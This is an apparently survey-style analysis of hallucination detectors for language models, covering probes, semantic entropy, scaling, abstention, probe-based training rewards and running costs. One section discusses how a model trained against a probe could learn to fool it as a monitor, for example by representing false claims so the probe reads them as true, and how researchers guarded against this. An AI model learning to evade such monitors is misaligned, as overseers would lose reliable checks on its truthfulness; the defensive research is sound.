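| Models | TruthfulQA: SAPLMA | TruthfulQA: SelfCheckGPT | HaluBench: SAPLMA | HaluBench: SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B → 70B | 0.66 → 0.75 | 0.54 → 0.56 | 0.82 → 0.91 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3, 8B → 32B | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.57 → 0.56 | 0.89 → 0.86 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
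| Gemma 3, 4B → 12B | 0.63 → 0.66 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.90 → 0.94 | 0.64 → 0.46 |

They conclude that size helps their own probe, DRIFT, on TruthfulQA but is irrelevant on HaluBench, where they say all 12 models scored within 0.07 of the average. The HaluBench claim is too strong, because one model was about 0.10 below the average and both DRIFT and SAPLMA gained about 0.08 from the smaller Llama to the larger. TruthfulQA also supplies the answers to be judged, and HaluBench probably does too. The results therefore show that larger models are often better at judging text they read, which fits Obeso and colleagues' finding, but not whether a larger model's own errors are harder to detect.

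### Why size may not be the cause

The two Llama models differ in release (3.1 and 3.3) as well as size, and they behave differently when unsure. On the hard factual questions of SimpleQA, the 8B model attempted 10% and the 70B model attempted 76%. Differences between families can also be larger than differences between sizes. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA scored 0.87 with Qwen2.5-72B and 0.75 with Llama-3.3-70B, although the two models are almost the same size.

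Obeso and colleagues also used a different set of trivia questions for each model, with equal numbers that the model always got right and always got wrong. Both models therefore have the same error rate in the test, but the 70B model's errors come from questions that are hard even for a large model. If the errors that are easiest to detect disappear first as models improve, a detector's average score falls even if it detects each remaining error as well as before.

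The choice of questions can matter more than the drop between the two models. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports that semantic entropy on Llama 3.2 3B had an AUROC of 0.88 on trivia, 0.74 on biomedical questions and 0.69 on medical questions. The model answered 64%, 48% and 22% of these correctly, respectively. Detection worked best where the model made the fewest errors, so a low error rate doesn't by itself make errors hard to detect. But a lower error rate doesn't always make detection easier either, since with Gemma 3 4B, semantic entropy did slightly better on biomedical questions than on trivia.

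A cleaner test would compare models from one family, trained the same way, on questions they all get wrong. Until someone runs that test, the fall in semantic entropy between the two Llama models is suggestive but may have little to do with size.

### Tests on closed models

Few tests cover the leading closed models, whose activations customers can't read. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY tested 13 detectors on three OpenAI models and Llama-3.3-70B. Their seven data sets include questions about finance and law, summaries of invented financial texts, and amounts on handwritten cheques. The table gives results for GPT-5.4, the newest model they tested, averaged over the seven sets.

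| Detector | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.48–0.62 |
| Graded similarity between the answers, without sorting them into groups | 0.65 | 0.54–0.77 |
| Variation in output confidence between the answers | 0.69 | 0.56–0.81 |
| Trained classifier combining similarity and output confidence | 0.68 | 0.63–0.81 |

(GPT-5.4 returned the probability of each word it chose, though no alternatives, so O'Reilly's statement that OpenAI returns no probabilities for its GPT-5 models doesn't hold for every version.)

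Semantic entropy did little better than guessing. For 39% to 99% of the questions that models answered wrongly, depending on the data set, all the samples fell into one group, so the entropy was zero. At first sight, this looks like the failure expected from a strong model that repeats its errors.

But the answers did vary. On the financial summaries, graded similarity had an AUROC of 0.75 with GPT-5.4 while semantic entropy had 0.49, although both used the same ten answers per question. The gap probably comes from how the answers were grouped for semantic entropy. Pawar and colleagues turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped answers with similar lists, instead of testing whether the answers imply each other. This method can easily treat two dates a year apart, or two amounts that differ by one digit, as the same answer, even though such differences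 matter on a cheque.

Detection also did not get steadily worse as models became more capable. The AUROC of graded similarity was higher for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-4.1-mini, at 0.75 versus 0.47 on the financial summaries and 0.77 versus 0.58 on the cheques. Among the models tested on most of the text data sets, detection was weakest for Llama-3.3-70B, where the best detector on each set averaged an AUROC of only 0.64. Pawar and colleagues caution that their results don't show capability caused these differences. Their data sets have at most 200 questions each, and on every one the leading detector's margin of error overlaps with that of at least one other detector.

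*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) also reports modest results for GPT-4.1. Discrete semantic entropy averaged 0.63 over eight question sets. It reached 0.76 on trivia, close to the 0.79 average in the *Nature* study of much smaller models, but only 0.53 on grade-school maths. A length-adjusted measure based on word probabilities averaged 0.62 for GPT-4.1 and 0.65 for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, a difference well within the noise on individual sets.

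Sampling still works on strong models, though, since the two-answer check by Kalai and colleagues caught many errors by leading models of 2025. None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Errors late in long answers

A model generates each part of a long answer from the text it has already written, including any mistakes, so one error could lead to others. Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that this problem gets worse as language models get bigger, making them less reliable. Chakrabarti had 11 open models from three families write long answers, labelled the claims using Claude with web search, and estimated how the share of false claims changed from the start of an answer to the end.

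The table shows results for the Qwen3 family on LongFact++, a set of prompts that Obeso and colleagues wrote to elicit long factual answers. The last two columns are calculated from the two before them.

| Model | False at the start | Relative rise | False at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
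| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

The largest model's rate of false claims rises the most in relative terms over the course of an answer, mainly because it starts low. In percentage points, the 4B model's rate rises the most. The largest model makes fewer false claims than every smaller model at both the start and the end of an answer, and its rate at the end is still far below the smallest model's rate at the start.

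Percentage points have a weakness too, since a model that is already wrong 63% of the time has less room to get worse. Chakrabarti also estimated the rise in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of false to true claims, which partly allows for this. That rise was 0.40 for the 0.6B model, 1.00 for the 4B model and 1.14 for the 32B model, with overlapping margins of error for the last two. So the decline within an answer gets steeper with model size among the smallest models, but there is little sign that this continues above 4 billion parameters.

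These estimates are for a typical answer. On average across all answers, 63% of the 0.6B model's claims and 25% of the 32B model's were false. These averages also contradict the paper's title.

The decline within an answer is still a problem, since the 32B model makes two and a half times as many false claims at the end as at the start. Part of the reason may be that a model mentions the best-known facts first and then runs out of them. Chakrabarti argues that errors also cause further errors. In answers that contained both true and false claims, Qwen3-8B made a false claim 50% of the time after a false one and 29% of the time after a true one. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 68% and 48%. The ratio between the two rates grows with model size, but the difference stays at about 20 points. But neighbouring claims tend to be about the same thing, so an obscure subject could produce two false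 claims in a row without the first causing the second.

An experiment by Chakrabarti gives more direct evidence. As a smaller model wrote an answer, a larger model from the same family computed its own probabilities for each next word. Where the two models' probabilities diverged strongly, Chakrabarti made the smaller model less likely to choose words for which the difference was unusually far from its average. This removed 35% to 74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer. However, the method uses the larger model's probabilities, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge. Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper limit, not as a method that someone could deploy without the larger model.

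The most relevant finding for detectors is that semantic entropy drops after the first claim in a run of false claims. In the four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, Chakrabarti found that it was 28% to 34% lower on the false claims that directly followed the first, which were almost four times as numerous. The first false claims also had lower entropy in larger models, falling from 0.37 nats in the 0.6B model to 0.26 in the 8B model.

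A lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse detection. If true claims late in an answer also have lower entropy, the false ones may still rank above them. Chakrabarti measured only false claims and left a direct comparison of detectors for later work. The result suggests that a fixed threshold will miss more of the follow-on errors, so a detector based on sampling is most likely to catch an error at the start of a run.

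### When fewer answers are false

Suppose that a model gives 100 false answers out of 1,000, instead of 300 as in the earlier example. A detector with the same 70% recall and 10% false positive rate then gives these results:

| | False answers | True answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If the system withholds every flagged answer, 30 of the remaining 840 are false, or 3.6%. The error rate falls by a slightly larger proportion than it did with 300 false answers, but the detector catches 70 errors instead of 210 and wrongly flags 90 true answers instead of 70, so most of its flags are now wrong.

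The balance keeps shifting as the error rate falls:

| False answers per 1,000 | Errors caught | True answers flagged | True answers flagged per error caught | Error rate after withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 210 | 70 | 0.3 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 70 | 90 | 1.3 | 3.6% |
| 50 | 35 | 95 | 2.7 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 7 | 99 | 14 | 0.3% |

In general, if e is the share of answers that are false,

true answers flagged per error caught = (false positive rate × (1 − e)) ÷ (recall × e)

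Withholding flagged answers is worthwhile only if the harm of a false answer, divided by the value of a true one, exceeds the number of true answers withheld for each false one caught. At 300 errors per 1,000 answers, withholding is worthwhile even if a false answer does only half as much harm as a true answer does good. At ten errors per 1,000, a false answer has to do at least 14 times as much harm as a true answer does good. That may hold for a drug dose, but probably not for a film recommendation.

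The calculation changes if a flag leads to a check instead of a refusal. With 100 false answers, a person who checks the 160 flagged answers needs about 2.3 checks per error, compared with ten when checking at random, so the detector makes checking 4.4 times as efficient. With ten false answers, the person needs about 15 checks per error instead of 100, so checking is 6.6 times as efficient. Relative to random checking, the detector therefore helps more when errors are rare, even though it finds fewer of them in total.

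This assumes the detector's accuracy stays the same. If its recall fell to 55%, as semantic entropy's did on trivia between the two Llama models, it would catch 55 of the 100 errors and leave an error rate of 5.3%. Operators also have to reset the detector's threshold when they switch models, because a threshold that flagged 10% of the old model's true answers may flag a different share of the new model's.

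### Using a probe to make a model abstain

Obeso and colleagues tested abstention on SimpleQA, a set of hard questions that even Llama-3.3-70B usually gets wrong. Their test shows how many right answers are lost by withholding. The next table gives right and wrong answers per 1,000 questions, calculated from their published rates with the probe's threshold at 0.5.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with probe | Wrong, with probe |
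|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 | 549 | 96 | 95 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 | 240 | 29 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 544 | 21 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 81 | 11 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44 | 750 | 13 | 99 |

For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe removed 83% of the wrong answers, but also 55% of the right ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, the probe raises the model's score from about −340 to about zero, which is also what the model would score by declining every question. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of right answers too high for practical use.

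The LoRA probe did much worse on SimpleQA than on trivia. On the 70B model's trivia answers, it caught 95% of the errors while wrongly flagging 10% of the true answers. On SimpleQA, it caught fewer errors and wrongly flagged more than half of the true answers. Unlike the trivia test, SimpleQA includes borderline questions that the model gets right only some of the time. The SimpleQA test also stops an answer if any token scores too high, so one doubtful side remark can block a correct answer. The researchers also constrained the SimpleQA version of the probe more tightly, to preserve the model's normal behavior. It is hard to say how much each difference contributes, but a score on clear-cut questions is a poor guide to a detector's performance on hard ones, which make up more of what it has to judge as models improve.

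The comparison of OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini suggests that training a model to abstain can lose far fewer right answers than using a probe. The newer model may also differ in other ways, and Llama would have lost fewer right answers with a less strict threshold. Still, if a developer can train a model to abstain, that looks better than using a probe to make it abstain. It would be better to use the probe to trigger a web search, because the system could then keep the right answers that the probe flagged.

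Training a LoRA probe slightly changes the model. Obeso and colleagues also noticed that, with few constraints on those changes, the model sometimes became more cautious as a side effect. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B gave a wrong name for a referee, as it had before, but added that it could not confirm the name. They present this as anecdotal.

### Using probes as training rewards

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to change a model's behavior. Rewarding a model for true statements normally requires looking up each claim, which is slow. Their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), instead uses probes to grade the model's attempts to fix its errors.

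The method starts with labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's model, extracted about 5 million claims from texts written by Gemma-3-12B and checked them with web search. The researchers trained four probes on Gemma's activations from these labels, and the system uses them in three steps:

1. While Gemma writes a long answer, one probe marks where each claim begins and ends, and a second estimates whether the claim is false.
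2. If the second probe's score is high enough, a separate prompt asks Gemma whether to keep, correct or retract the claim, and has it write a suitable continuation.
3. The other two probes grade the result, one for corrections and one for retractions. In training, reinforcement learning makes highly graded results more likely. In use, Gemma writes 32 versions, and the system picks the most common choice of action and then the version with the best grade.

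The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model on long factual answers. Most of the reduction came from checks at run time. For every 100 false claims by the original model, training alone prevented 10. Inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it prevented another 35 by making later errors less likely. Corrections and retractions eliminated a net 13 more, leaving 42.

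The checks also help the original Gemma, which had no such training: the probes and inserted corrections cut its hallucinations by roughly 31%. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the same work, attributes 24.9 points of that to the effect of inserted corrections on later text. Training alone cuts hallucinations by 10%, and training and checks together cut them by 58%. The combined reduction is larger than the sum of the two partly because training also taught the model to write better corrections, and partly because the system chooses among 32 versions.

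The trained model made almost as many claims per answer as before training (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less. With inserted corrections, the number fell 7% to 59.1, which may explain a small part of the overall reduction in errors. Scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed about the same, apart from a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

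Gemini labelled both the training data and the test results. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, training could reward Gemma for writing what Gemini accepts, and this would look like an improvement in the test results. Prasad and colleagues checked many labels by hand to limit this risk.

The large share from inserted corrections matters for how useful detectors are in general. If one early error leads to several later ones, as Chakrabarti argues, catching it can prevent the others, but only if the detector runs while the model writes rather than on the finished answer. The example of 1,000 separate answers leaves out this effect, so it understates what a detector can do in long texts.

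### Whether training on a probe spoils it as a monitor

If a developer rewards a model for scoring well on a probe, the model may learn to do so without becoming more truthful. For instance, it could learn to represent false claims in a way that the probe classifies as true. The scores would then improve, but the probe would no longer be useful as a monitor.

Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the text that the trained model writes. Changes in the trained model's activations can therefore affect the reward only by changing its text. The model could still learn to write false corrections that fool the frozen copy, but separate checks using Gemini showed that true corrections became more common during training.

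After training, the researchers also ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's. The probes chose among the 32 versions about as well as they did with the frozen copy's activations, so the training had not made them useless.

The probes that detect false claims also still worked after training. At a fixed threshold, 85% of their flags were correct, and they caught 56% of the false claims. Before training, the probe that classifies claims had an AUROC of 0.94, but that test was easier because it used the original model's activations and Gemini supplied the claim boundaries. The two results are therefore not directly comparable, and the probes may have lost some accuracy.

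This is also a mild test of the worry. The reward came from the probes that grade corrections and retractions, and two other probes did the monitoring, so training never rewarded the model for avoiding the monitor's flags. Training ran for only 360 steps on one model with 12 billion parameters, and Prasad and colleagues say that further optimisation might change the outcome.

Rewarding a model directly for avoiding flags would be riskier. Even if the model never learned to evade the probe, training would mostly remove the false claims the probe can recognise and leave those it misses. The probe's recall would then fall even though the model had become more truthful. A developer who trains on one probe should therefore keep a second detector, with its own labels, out of training, and regularly check a random sample of claims that neither one flags.

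## What each method costs to run

The compute needed to run a detector depends mainly on how much extra text a model has to write. Sampling ten more answers to a question takes about ten times as much compute as the first answer, while running a probe on an answer the model has already written adds very little. But a probe must first be trained on labelled examples, and it needs activations that customers of closed models can't get.

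### Repeated answers

Semantic entropy usually requires eleven generations per question. The user sees one, and the other ten are sampled at a higher temperature for comparison. Kossen and colleagues estimate that methods with 5 to 10 samples use 5 to 10 times as much compute as a single answer. They think this may restrict semantic entropy to the most critical uses.

Grouping the ten answers by meaning could take another 90 steps, since they form 45 pairs and each pair needs an entailment check in both directions. The usual greedy procedure needs fewer because it compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. If all ten answers agree, it makes nine comparisons (18 checks). In the earlier example of a novel's date, six answers of 1912 followed by three of 1921 and one of 1909 take 12 comparisons, or at most 24 checks. The procedure makes all 45 comparisons only if all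 ten answers differ in meaning, and even then it can skip the second check in a pair whenever the first fails.

Entailment checks take little time if a small model does them. Li and colleagues found that scoring five answers by semantic entropy took 74 milliseconds per question, while writing the answers took more than four seconds. If a large language model judges entailment instead, as in the *Nature* study's tests on sentence-length answers, every check requires another model call.

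The next table gives current prices in dollars per million tokens. The prices come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*, Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* and The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands GPT-6 lineup with cheaper Sol and Luna models*. Cached input is text that the provider has recently processed and can reuse.

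| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | – | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | – | 0.50 |

Caching makes repeated answers much cheaper when the prompt is long. Suppose a lawyer asks Astra about a document of 10,000 tokens and gets an answer of 200 tokens. The first answer costs 8.8 cents, including 8 cents for reading the document. With the document cached, each further answer costs only 1.2 cents, so eleven answers cost 20.8 cents, or 2.4 times as much as one. For a question of 50 tokens, caching saves almost nothing, and eleven answers cost about eleven times as much as one.

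Shorter samples also reduce the amount of text the model has to generate. In experiments by Kossen and colleagues, full-sentence answers took about six times as many tokens as answers given "as briefly as possible". A system could show the user a full sentence but compare ten brief answers, generating about 2.7 sentences' worth of text in total, instead of 11 if it compared ten full sentences. The comparison would cover only the main fact in the sentence.

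Drawing more than ten or so samples is rarely worth the extra compute. *HEDGE* (2025), which tested detectors on questions about images, found that scores levelled off at 10 to 15 samples and further samples rarely added more than 0.01 to 0.02 to the AUROC. The Bayesian estimate by Ciosek and colleagues needed 59% of the usual samples, so it would take about six extra answers instead of ten.

Hidden reasoning makes every sample more expensive, because providers charge for it as output. If Astra writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer, the answer costs about 9 cents instead of 0.8, and ten more samples cost 88 cents. Shortening the answers saves little, because most of the text is reasoning. Each sample also needs its own chain of reasoning, because the answer is usually fixed by the end of the chain, and samples that shared one would agree whether or not the answer was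 right.

Long texts also multiply the computation. The method that Farquhar and colleagues designed for biographies needs 18 new answers per claim. Their 21 biographies had about seven claims each, so checking one takes nearly 130 short answers, plus the calls that extract the claims and write the questions.

A system can generate samples in parallel, so ten don't have to take ten times as long as one. But it can't flag an answer until the slowest sample is finished, so the user either waits or reads the answer before the warning appears. Paying for faster output can shorten the wait. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 has a mode that writes up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

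### Measured running times

Li and colleagues timed detectors on Llama-3.2-3B with a single GPU, using up to 100 questions from each of four data sets. The table gives averages.

| Detector | Extra answers per question | Extra tokens per question | Seconds per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| SAPLMA | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 3 | 10.9 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 1 | 68 | 173.9 |
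| SelfCheckGPT, inference version | 5 | 224 | 441.1 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 224 | 443.8 |

Semantic entropy took about 100 times as long as output confidence. These figures seem to leave out the time taken to generate the original answers, which a fairer comparison would include. Five samples for each of the 100 questions took about 435 seconds, so one answer to each probably takes about 87 seconds. Output confidence and SAPLMA therefore add about 5% to answering time, while semantic entropy with five samples adds about 500%.

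Some of these times depend more on the implementation than on the method. A model can judge its own answer with a single token, "True" or "False", but in this test it wrote 68 tokens. The version of P(True) that Kossen and colleagues used puts sampled answers in the prompt, so it takes about as much compute as sampling. Li and colleagues list only 5.1 seconds for SAR, another detector that needs five samples, so that figure must leave out the time to generate them. Their semantic entropy probe has the longest time, 453 seconds, but most of that presumably went into generating samples for its training labels. Once trained, it scores an answer in 0.9 milliseconds.

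For a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report 9.6 milliseconds per prompt to extract the activations, after 15.6 seconds of loading. Detection then adds 2.1 milliseconds with a detector that uses only word probabilities, 111 milliseconds with SAPLMA and 1.2 seconds with DRIFT. The 9.6 milliseconds probably don't include running the model. The paper elsewhere calls the 15.6 seconds a disk load, and dividing that time by the 1,634 TruthfulQA prompts gives almost 9.6 milliseconds, so the per-prompt figure seems to be the time needed to read saved activations.

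Software probably accounts for most of the extra time SAPLMA and DRIFT take. A linear probe on one layer of this model requires 8,192 multiplications, while the model requires about 70 billion for every token it writes. DRIFT was about as accurate as SAPLMA but took 11 times as long and used 4.2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.6 for SAPLMA.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimate that SelfCheckGPT needs about ten minutes of GPU time per prompt on the 70B model. This is hard to believe, because TruthfulQA alone would then take 272 GPU-hours, or 34 hours on all eight of their GPUs, yet they say the full evaluation of a 70B model took 18 to 24 hours.

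The accuracy gained from generating extra text varies with the method. In Cherif's test of small models, an entailment check that needed no further answers had an AUROC of 0.58. Five more answers per question raised this to 0.64 with a simple measure of agreement and 0.69 with semantic entropy, after Cherif corrected the direction of the scores.

### Labels and training

A probe for short answers is cheap to build. Kossen and colleagues' semantic entropy probes need only ten samples for each training question, and no further sampling when they are used on new questions. Probes trained on correctness need labels, which a small model such as GPT-6 Luna can produce by comparing answers with references, for a few cents per thousand answers.

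However, a probe trained on few labeled answers can perform poorly. In the timing test by Li and colleagues, SAPLMA had about 60 training answers per data set, and its AUROC averaged 0.58. With the full training data, it averaged 0.72 on the same four sets. The size of the gap is uncertain because the timing test had only about 20 test answers per set.

Labels for long texts are far more expensive because they require web searches. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives a price of $10 per 1,000 search calls, plus the model's usual rate for the text retrieved. For two older small models, OpenAI charges a fixed 8,000 input tokens per search. If a search with GPT-6.2 Sol uses the same number of tokens, it costs 2.6 cents. Obeso and colleagues used more than 20,000 prompts. At ten searches per answer, labelling a data set of that size would cost about $5,200 with Sol or $14,800 with Astra,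 plus the cost of the text that the labelling model writes.

Whether the $5,200 is a lot depends on how many questions the system answers. Ten extra answers of 200 tokens cost about 2 cents per question at Sol's prices, so the same money would pay for sampling on about 250,000 questions. A popular product might answer that many in a day, while a small law firm might never reach that number.

A new model needs a new probe because its activations differ, but it may not need new labels. The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained worked nearly as well on text from other models, so a developer could probably run the old labelled texts through the new model and train a probe on the resulting activations.

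Sparse autoencoders take more computation than probes. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 activations per token in each layer, so computing all the features of a 131,072-feature autoencoder for one layer takes about 470 million multiplications per token, or about 5% of the model's own computation. Running one on each of the 13 layers that HalluSAE draws on would add about two thirds to the model's computation. But a detector that uses only 100 features can usually compute those alone, which takes fewer than 400,000 multiplications per token. Most of the work is then in training the autoencoder and finding out which features matter. Google has published autoencoders for Gemma 2, but users of a model without published autoencoders would have to train their own.

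### What customers of closed models can run

The detectors that cost the least to run need the most access to the model. OpenAI or Anthropic could run a probe on every answer for a tiny fraction of the cost of generating it, but their customers can't run one because they don't have access to the model's internal activations. If the provider also withholds word probabilities, customers can only ask the model to state its confidence, which is cheap, or generate repeated answers, each billed at the full output price. Customers who rent an open model through a service that returns only text face the same limits.

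Customers can also run the closed model's answer through a separate open model, either to apply a probe or, as *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, to compute the answer's token-level entropy. Processing an existing answer takes much less compute than generating one. It also doesn't require a large cluster, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu extracted a 70B model's activations on one GPU with 46 gigabytes of memory by compressing the weights to 4 bits.

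### Other ways to spend the money

Instead of generating ten extra answers, a user could spend the same money on a better first answer or a different kind of check. The table compares the costs for 1,000 questions of 50 tokens each, with 200-token answers. The calculation uses 350 input tokens and 10 output tokens for a judge, 2,000 tokens for reasoning, and 8,000 retrieved tokens for a search.

| Option | Cost per 1,000 questions |
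|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol, one answer | $2.10 |
| Sol, with GPT-6 Luna as judge | $2.14 |
| Sol, with a second answer | $4.20 |
| Sol, with GPT-6.2 Astra as judge | $5.30 |
| Astra, one answer | $8.40 |
| Sol, with reasoning | $22.10 |
| Sol, with ten more answers | $23.10 |
| Sol, with one web search per question | $28.10 |

Asking Sol once and then sampling ten extra answers costs nearly three times as much as asking Astra once. Sampling on a cheap model is therefore hard to justify unless it removes more errors than switching to a larger model would.

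A rough comparison suggests spending on a larger model to get more right answers and on a detector to get fewer wrong ones. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Claude Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, Fable took the lead on AA-Omniscience mainly because it answered more questions correctly. Its hallucination rate, 55%, was only average. The two-answer check by Kalai and colleagues also doubles the cost, but it mainly removes wrong answers. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ.

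Reasoning costs about as much as ten samples here, and its effect on errors has been uneven. Combining reasoning with sampling is very expensive. Generating eleven answers with reasoning to each of 1,000 questions costs $243.

Judging is cheap because it uses mostly input tokens, which cost a fifth as much as output tokens for all four models in the price table. Using Astra to judge Sol's answers costs less than half as much as using Astra to answer the questions. Luna costs almost nothing as a judge, but without a search it can catch only errors about facts it learned in training.

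Web search is the most expensive option in the table, and it may cost more than the table shows. In a forum post, *Heads up*, a developer describes using OpenAI's search tool 57 times at a listed price of 3 cents and paying $4.41, the price of 147 searches. OpenAI's support explained that one request can trigger several searches, each billed separately. At about 2.6 searches per request, the cost in the last row of the table would be nearly $70. Kossen and colleagues also note that looking facts up can add considerable delay. However, a search can correct an error that sampling can only flag.

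### Falling prices

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, about eleven months of price decline would offset a tenfold overhead, so a check that is too expensive today may be affordable next year.

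The price of a given ability falls fastest when models have only just reached it, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter after two years. A tenfold drop takes about six months at the first rate and 18 months at the second. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. None of them tests for hallucinations, so the cost of reaching a given error rate may fall faster or slower.

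When tokens get cheaper, eleven answers still cost about eleven times as much as one, and the same money could still buy a single answer from a more expensive model. Lower prices favour sampling only where the absolute cost was the obstacle, for example in a hospital that would pay 10 cents for a safer answer but not a dollar. Search fees may not fall as fast as token prices. With a model as cheap as Luna, the $10 fee for 1,000 searches already makes up more than 90% of their total cost.

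### Using a cheap detector to choose answers for an expensive one

A system doesn't have to sample every question. Suppose a probe scores every answer, and the system generates ten more answers only for the 20% with the most doubtful scores. The average number of generations per question is

1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3

instead of 11. For a model priced like Sol, that is $6.30 per 1,000 questions instead of $23.10.

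Sampling only the answers that the probe marks as doubtful saves compute, but it may reduce accuracy because any errors the probe passes are never checked. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are false, and 75 of these are among the 200 marked doubtful. The system can then catch at most 75. If the model repeats a quarter of those 75 errors in every sample, and the system clears any answer on which all the samples agree, only about 56 stay flagged. Using the samples to adjust the probe's score would be safer than letting them overrule it.

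The best evidence that such combinations can work comes from a different task, detecting misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a probe scores each query, and a language model judges those that score within a set distance of the threshold. The combination gave a better tradeoff between cost and accuracy than either method alone, and the error rate was lowest when only some of the queries went to the language model. Using a second stage on selected cases can therefore be more accurate than using it on all of them, at least when the first stage is reliable where it is confident. Probes for false answers may not meet that condition, because they often do worse on unfamiliar questions.

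Liu proposes a similar sequence for hallucinations that starts with output confidence and runs other detectors only on the questions that remain. The first stage settles 57% of the questions, and Liu estimates that the whole sequence takes 72% of the computation needed to run every detector on every question. If the first stage takes no extra computation, as Liu says, the total should be at most 43%, since only 43% of the questions go further. Elsewhere, Liu says the first stage settles 75%. These figures don't measure how many errors the sequence misses.

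Combining detectors doesn't always improve accuracy, and adding a weak detector to a good one can reduce it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a classifier on the scores of four of their own detectors. Its AUROC was 0.03 lower than that of the best single detector on TruthfulQA and 0.06 lower on RAGTruth. On HaluBench they report a gain of 0.04, to 0.96, but one of the four detectors had scored 0.97 alone. They combined the scores on every answer, so their results don't rule out a two-stage system that uses a second detector only for doubtful cases.

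The second stage could also be a web search. Searching once for each of the doubtful 20% of questions adds $5.20 per 1,000 questions, compared with $4.20 for ten samples. If each request triggers 2.6 billed searches, the cost rises to about $13. Unlike sampling, a search can expose an error that the model repeats in every answer.
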